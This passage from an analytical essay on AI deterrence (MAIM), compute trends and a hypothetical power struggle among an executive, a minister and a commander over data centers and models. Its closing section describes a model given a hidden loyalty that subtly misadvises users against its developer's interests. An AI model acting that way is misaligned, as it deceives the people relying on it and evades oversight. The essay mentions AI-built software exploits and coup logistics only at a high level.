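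Critics doubt that it would work between the United States and China. RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) made an early case against it, and Mazarr restates the main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have an obvious threshold for striking. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily start a war by mistake.

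Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players acting for the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he has not yet seen it stop either.

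In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks some of them and may lack the rest. For example, AI progress is gradual, so a government may never see a single step that clearly justifies an attack. The saboteur also risks retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

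In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that governments will misjudge their rivals' progress if they mainly count chips and data centers. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because the company had improved its algorithms. A government that fears it has missed a rival's progress may attack because it expects the rival to attack first.

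*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to contrast nuclear rivalry with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify a strike when π is 0.5, and more than 910 when π is 0.1. According to the paper, nothing similar restrains the AGI race, because the loser would have no credible way to strike back.

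Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the critics are using the wrong standard. MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike or proof of who carried out an attack. They propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which leaves time to act. They also argue that the race itself causes most of the dangers the critics describe, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce them.

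The reply deals fairly well with the complaint that MAIM lacks secure retaliation. It is weaker on stability. Mazarr points out that MAIM makes first strikes part of the system, the reverse of what kept Cold War deterrence stable. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack, then protect and disperse their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend that the United States rely on resilience.

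Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. One reason, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if projects became so secure that only missiles could stop them. For the partners, the most dangerous time may be when one of them is building a bunker for its chips while the others still keep theirs in ordinary buildings, because the others will soon be unable to disable that partner's chips.

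### Sabotage inside one state

Some of the objections to MAIM are weaker when the parties are in the same country. The minister may need to disable only one or two sites, probably knows people who work there, and can monitor the sites' electricity use. Cutting the power for an afternoon sends a warning without doing much damage, and is unlikely to provoke a nuclear strike. Even a delay of a few months might be enough if the minister and the commander can use the time to remove the executive.

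However, the partners also rule a population that may want to remove all three. If the AI runs the police and pays the army, switching it off endangers the minister as well as the executive. The executive may therefore treat the minister's threat to do so as a bluff, though the shared danger also gives all three partners a reason to avoid a fight.

A more serious problem is that a partner is much easier to remove than a state. If the United States sabotages a Chinese data center, China still has its army and its hackers, and can sabotage American data centers in return. The minister can cut off the executive's electricity only as long as the grid operator obeys the minister. The executive could have the minister arrested instead of protecting the data center, if that is easier.

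The minister could instruct several deputies to cut the power if the minister disappears. This would deter the executive only if the executive knew about it, and the executive would then start looking for the deputies. Once the minister was in prison, the deputies might also decide they would rather work for the executive.

The executive could try to reassure the others instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it would not misuse powerful AI. The options include writing respect for those countries' sovereignty into the rules US models follow and using hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities. The executive could similarly train the partners' model to refuse any order to act against one of them. But the minister's engineers would need a way to verify that the training had worked, and the executive could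 leave the rule out of the next version.

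## Cases in which data centers do not decide the outcome

If the executive shuts the minister out of the data center and withholds every new version of the model, the minister could still buy a gaming computer and run a freely available model on it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run freely available models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that remains true, a partner can have a capable model without the secret weights or a data center.

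### How fast the need for compute is falling

Developers need less training compute each year to reach a given capability, because their algorithms and data improve. The size of this reduction is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at roughly 2- to 6-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The 60-fold figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from a weighted average over several levels of capability, and the median was only 16. Ho warns that all such estimates rest on little data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

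Suppose the commander's 10,000 H100e can train a certain model in three months. The minister's 64 could train it in the same time once the compute needed had fallen 156-fold. At Ho's best guess for the rate of decline, that would take 2.2 years. It would take about 15 months if the compute needed fell 50-fold a year, and more than seven years if it fell 2-fold a year.

A partner who already has a model cares more about the compute needed to run it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open-weight models to estimate how fast that amount is falling. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. The paper then subtracts the part of the price decline that is due to cheaper hardware. Much of the remaining decline comes with new models, so the minister gains mainly by replacing the frozen copy of Kimi K3 with a smaller model that someone else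 has published.

### What a gaming card could run in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now far too large for a gaming card. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so it would take 49 of them just to hold K3's weights. A user can instead keep most of a model in the computer's ordinary memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how Axel Labs ran a model with 748 billion weights on a single RTX 4090, the previous generation of card, in a machine with a lot of ordinary memory. But that memory is much slower than the card's own, so this method suits someone who has only a few questions and can wait for the answers.

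Models small enough to fit on the card are better evidence. One of them is Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026. Its 27 billion weights take up about 17 GB at four bits each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. The model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind an open-weight model with 1.7 trillion weights (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

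The best closed models had reached that level in March or April. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches a score of 51 to GPT-5.4 from early March, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 from April a score of 55. So Qwen was about four or five months behind when it came out, and seven to nine months behind by early December.

A second index gives a similar result. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists Qwen at 303 on the company's Progress Index and the best model of this size, Nanbeige4.3-33B, at 306. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had reached 323 by early June, so the small models were at least six months behind in December.

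Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months still holds on general tests. It is a less reliable guide to real work, and Epoch warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests. Qwen's score fell to 20 when Artificial Analysis made its Intelligence Index harder, according to the company's *Qwen3.8 27B*. The gap between Qwen and Moonshot's best model grew from 5 points in the summer to 26 on the harder index, partly because Moonshot had a newer Kimi model by then. Qwen also took almost half an hour per task.

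Small models also hold less factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that an earlier Qwen of the same size matched a version of GPT-5 on the overall index, but scored −42 on a test of factual knowledge and avoiding made-up answers, compared with −10 for GPT-5. A minister could look up some of the missing facts, but the card's memory is harder to work around, because Qwen's weights leave only 15 GB for the record of a conversation and working space.

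*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights, in roughly 18 months. On the August index, Qwen already scored within a point of GLM-5.2. Either progress is much faster than Osman expected or the index left out much of what makes a large model useful. Qwen's low score on the harder index makes the second explanation more likely.

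### Why the larger holder gains too

Whoever has the most chips benefits from the same advances. If better models make every chip ten times as productive, the executive still gets 15,625 times as much work done as the minister, so the minister is no closer to winning a race to train the next model or any other contest that depends on this ratio.

The executive may even gain more from efficiency improvements than a small holder does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes, both more useful in larger training runs, could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. In one comparison, an older design needed 6 times as much compute as a modern one in a very small run, and 26 times as much in a run 30 times as large. Epoch AI finds this suggestive but not conclusive, because the paper extrapolates from tiny experiments to runs about 100,000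 times as large. Better data may explain much of the progress instead, and a small holder can use better data too.

Efficiency gains help the minister catch up when a job has a fixed size. After a hundredfold gain, the minister could use the same 64 H100e to process all the calls and messages of a country of 50 million, instead of 1 percent of them. The executive could already process them all, so would gain almost nothing. The minister would have practically caught up in surveillance but would remain just as far behind in AI research.

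The minister is unlikely to close the gap by buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), each year a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance, but the total computing power of the chips sold grows 2.5-fold. A partner with a fixed budget therefore gets more compute every year but a smaller share of the world's supply.

The trend could end with a single consumer card being enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Governments could then no longer restrain AI by controlling compute, and the executive could no longer restrain the minister that way either. That is a long way off, since training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett.

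### Jobs that need only a few copies

A partner who wants to break into a server needs one exploitable flaw, and finding it may take little compute. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $1,000 buys about 330 hours of chip time, or a little over five hours on the minister's 64 chips. This conversion is rough because the price of using a model covers more than chips.

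The executive's best defense is to find the flaws first. Suppose the executive's network has 20 flaws, and the executive, with far more compute, has a 95 percent chance of finding and fixing each one. On average, one flaw is left. If the minister has a 30 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, the minister gets in 26 percent of the time. With 200 flaws and the same chances, the minister gets in 95 percent of the time. More compute therefore protects a small, simple network quite well, but helps much less with a large, complex one.

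These invented figures treat the searches as independent, but searches by models with identical weights probably wouldn't be. If the executive's model misses a flaw while running on a million chips, the minister's copy is likely to miss it too. The minister might do better with a different model, even a weaker one, that makes different mistakes.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find and get the updates to users. In Epoch's test, Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws, and a million more chips would have done little to get the updates to users sooner. In 2026, Anthropic gave companies that maintain important software early access to its Mythos model so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, but Anthropic thought defending the world's systems might take years.

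A partner also needs a weapon design only once. If expert knowledge is all the partner lacks, a few copies of a model might supply it as well as a million could. Barnett reasons that if a model were that dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters able to run it, which would be much harder than monitoring the few sites that can train one.

But someone still has to build the weapon from the design. That takes materials, equipment, skilled people and tests, and tests can fail for reasons that no model predicted. The executive could use spare compute to compare more designs or to prepare a defense, but someone would have to build the defense too. How much the extra chips help depends on how much testing simulation can replace, which probably varies greatly between kinds of weapon.

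### Work finished before the split

The partners can't store chip time, but they can easily store what the chips produce. A token of text takes up about four bytes. In a day, the commander's 10,000 H100e could generate 1.7 trillion tokens, which would fit on a few ordinary drives weighing a couple of kilograms. The minister may lose access to the data center and still have everything its chips had already produced for the minister.

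Some of those results last much longer than others. A record of which officials took bribes or a good drone design may be useful for decades. A list of software flaws loses value as people fix them. If the executive's staff fix 5 percent of the remaining flaws each week, half the list is useless after about three months. A plan for winning over the garrisons may be out of date as soon as the executive replaces two of their commanders.

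A smaller model distilled from the large one might be the most valuable thing to prepare in advance. Epoch gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 40 percent fewer weights and needed only 3 percent of the original's training compute. That was a much simpler kind of model, so a partner shouldn't expect the same results today. Still, a minister who expected to lose the data center could use it to train a small model for the ministry's own work, then run that model on a few graphics cards in the basement.

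The executive can also store results, and can keep producing new ones. A stored plan goes out of date as the other side acts, unless a person or a model revises it. Stored results therefore matter most in a short struggle. The generals' revolt in Algiers lasted four days, and a well-prepared partner could get through four days with a few drives and a small computer. A two-year struggle would favor whoever still had the data center.

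Preparing also takes chip time, which the executive's administrators can see. If the minister's staff suddenly start running jobs day and night, the executive may suspect that the minister is about to leave, and may act first. The minister could avoid this by building up the stock slowly from the first day, when heavy use looks normal.

### Chips in other people's buildings

The minister could also look for compute that the executive doesn't control. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The five leading developers used 6.1 million of those running, which leaves roughly 6 to 10 million for everybody else, or at least six times what the executive has.

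Most of the computing power outside the leading AI developers is already in use. Epoch lists smaller AI companies, businesses running open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos or generate images among the likely users. Supply was tight in 2026, and the price of an hour on a chip rose by about 30 percent. The leading developers may also take a larger share. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's compute and their compute grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

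Renting 10,000 H100e at $3 an hour each would cost the minister $720,000 a day, or about $260 million a year. The price could be higher, since Anthropic's deal for the Colossus data centers works out at as much as $5.70 an hour. An interior minister with access to the state's accounts might be able to pay this, unless the executive had frozen them.

A minister who rents computing power abroad relies less on the executive but becomes dependent on the foreign owner. The owner can close the account, as Microsoft did to Unit 8200, and a foreign government can order it to. The owner might also copy the weights unless the minister used confidential computing. The minister would also need a working connection abroad, which the executive or the commander could cut.

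Many small sites at home would be harder to cut off. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers hold most AI computing power today, but expects chips to spread unless governments intervene. Barnett also thinks states may refuse to let anyone inspect chips at sensitive military sites. The commander could likewise refuse to let the other partners inspect chips.

Suppose the minister has 100 rooms around the country with 64 H100e in each, and the executive finds 80 of them. The other 20 rooms still have 1,280 H100e in total. They protect the minister much as hidden submarines protect a small nuclear state, but they have about a thousandth of the executive's computing power.

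Even with slow links between the rooms, each room can work on its own documents, because it has enough memory for a whole copy of K3. The links become a problem when one copy is spread over several sites, because each token has to pass through all of them in turn. If that adds 80 milliseconds per token, a single conversation can't run faster than about 12 tokens a second. The developers of Petals, a system for running models on volunteers' computers, reported in 2022 that a model with 176 billion weights produced about one token a second over the internet. That is fast enough for a person typing questions, but too slow for an agent that has to get through a million tokens.

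Training over slow links is harder because the machines have to keep combining what they have learned. Barnett says further advances might make it possible to train dangerous models across many small sites, but points out that this would still take a large amount of compute in total.

A partner could also break into someone else's data center and use its chips. One percent of the executive's million chips is as much as the commander owns, and on a busy site that use might go unnoticed for a while. But the executive's administrators can remove an intruder once they notice, so a partner could hardly depend on this access for work that takes months.

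### When something else is scarcer than compute

Suppose the partners decide to arrest 2,000 officials in one night. The model has to write 2,000 warrants of about 1,000 tokens each, which two servers would finish in under two hours at the speed Lambda measured. If each arrest takes four police officers, the partners also need 8,000 officers, and the executive's million chips can't supply them. The minister, who commands the police, can carry out the plan with two servers and doesn't need a data center.

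Technicians can also be scarce, and a data center is of little use to a partner if its engineers refuse to work for them. Legal authority can be scarce too, even after a coup. Police officers, banks and foreign cloud companies want to know who has the authority to give them instructions, so the partner they recognize as the government can get cooperation by letter that the others could not get even with many AI agents.

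AI may reduce some of these shortages by teaching new technicians or helping to design robots that replace the police. But building robots takes factories and time, and until enough of them exist, the executive can't replace the people the partner commands by running more copies of the AI.

#### The commander's troops outside the gate

Suppose the commander has given up the 10,000 H100e at the army base and now owns only one gaming computer. The executive's million chips are all on one site, which is realistic because Epoch AI estimates that the largest data center in 2026 holds 1.5 million H100e. The commander's soldiers guard the site.

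The executive has the passwords and can use the chips from anywhere, as long as the network cables work. The commander can't log in, but can order a soldier to cut the cables or the power. Either of them can therefore stop the work, so it can continue only if both cooperate.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds in cases like this. Each partner receives the average of what they add by joining, taken over every order in which the partners could join one at a time. If the working site is worth 100, the commander adds nothing by joining before the executive and 100 by joining after, so the commander's share is 50. The number of chips the commander owns doesn't affect that share.

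| Situation | Executive | Commander | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site needs the executive's passwords and the commander's consent | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The minister can also cut the power, and there are no generators | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| The executive could move elsewhere and keep 60 of the 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The engineers would work for the commander, who could get 40 alone | 30 | 70 | 0 |

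The values are invented, and the method assumes that the partners will reach a bargain and keep it, which is far from certain. Under these assumptions, the executive gains most from a second site beyond the commander's reach, and the commander gains most from getting to know the engineers.

All of this depends on the soldiers obeying the commander, which the Soviet plotters of August 1991 could not count on. The executive doesn't need a million chips to prepare a good offer for the colonel at the gate. If the colonel accepts, the commander loses the colonel's support and has only a gaming computer left.

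#### Whom the model obeys

The minister may also lack an obedient model. Both partners have the same weights, but the executive's company trained the model and may have given it the kind of secret loyalty that Forethought warns about. If so, the minister's copy might answer ordinary questions well but give slightly bad advice whenever the executive's interests are at stake. More chips would not help the minister then, because they would only run more copies of the same disloyal model.

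The minister could retrain the copy to remove a hidden loyalty, but would need to know what to look for, and current tests can't rule out a well-hidden one. For the most sensitive questions, the minister might be safer running a weaker public model on a gaming graphics card, if its developer has no ties to any of the three partners.
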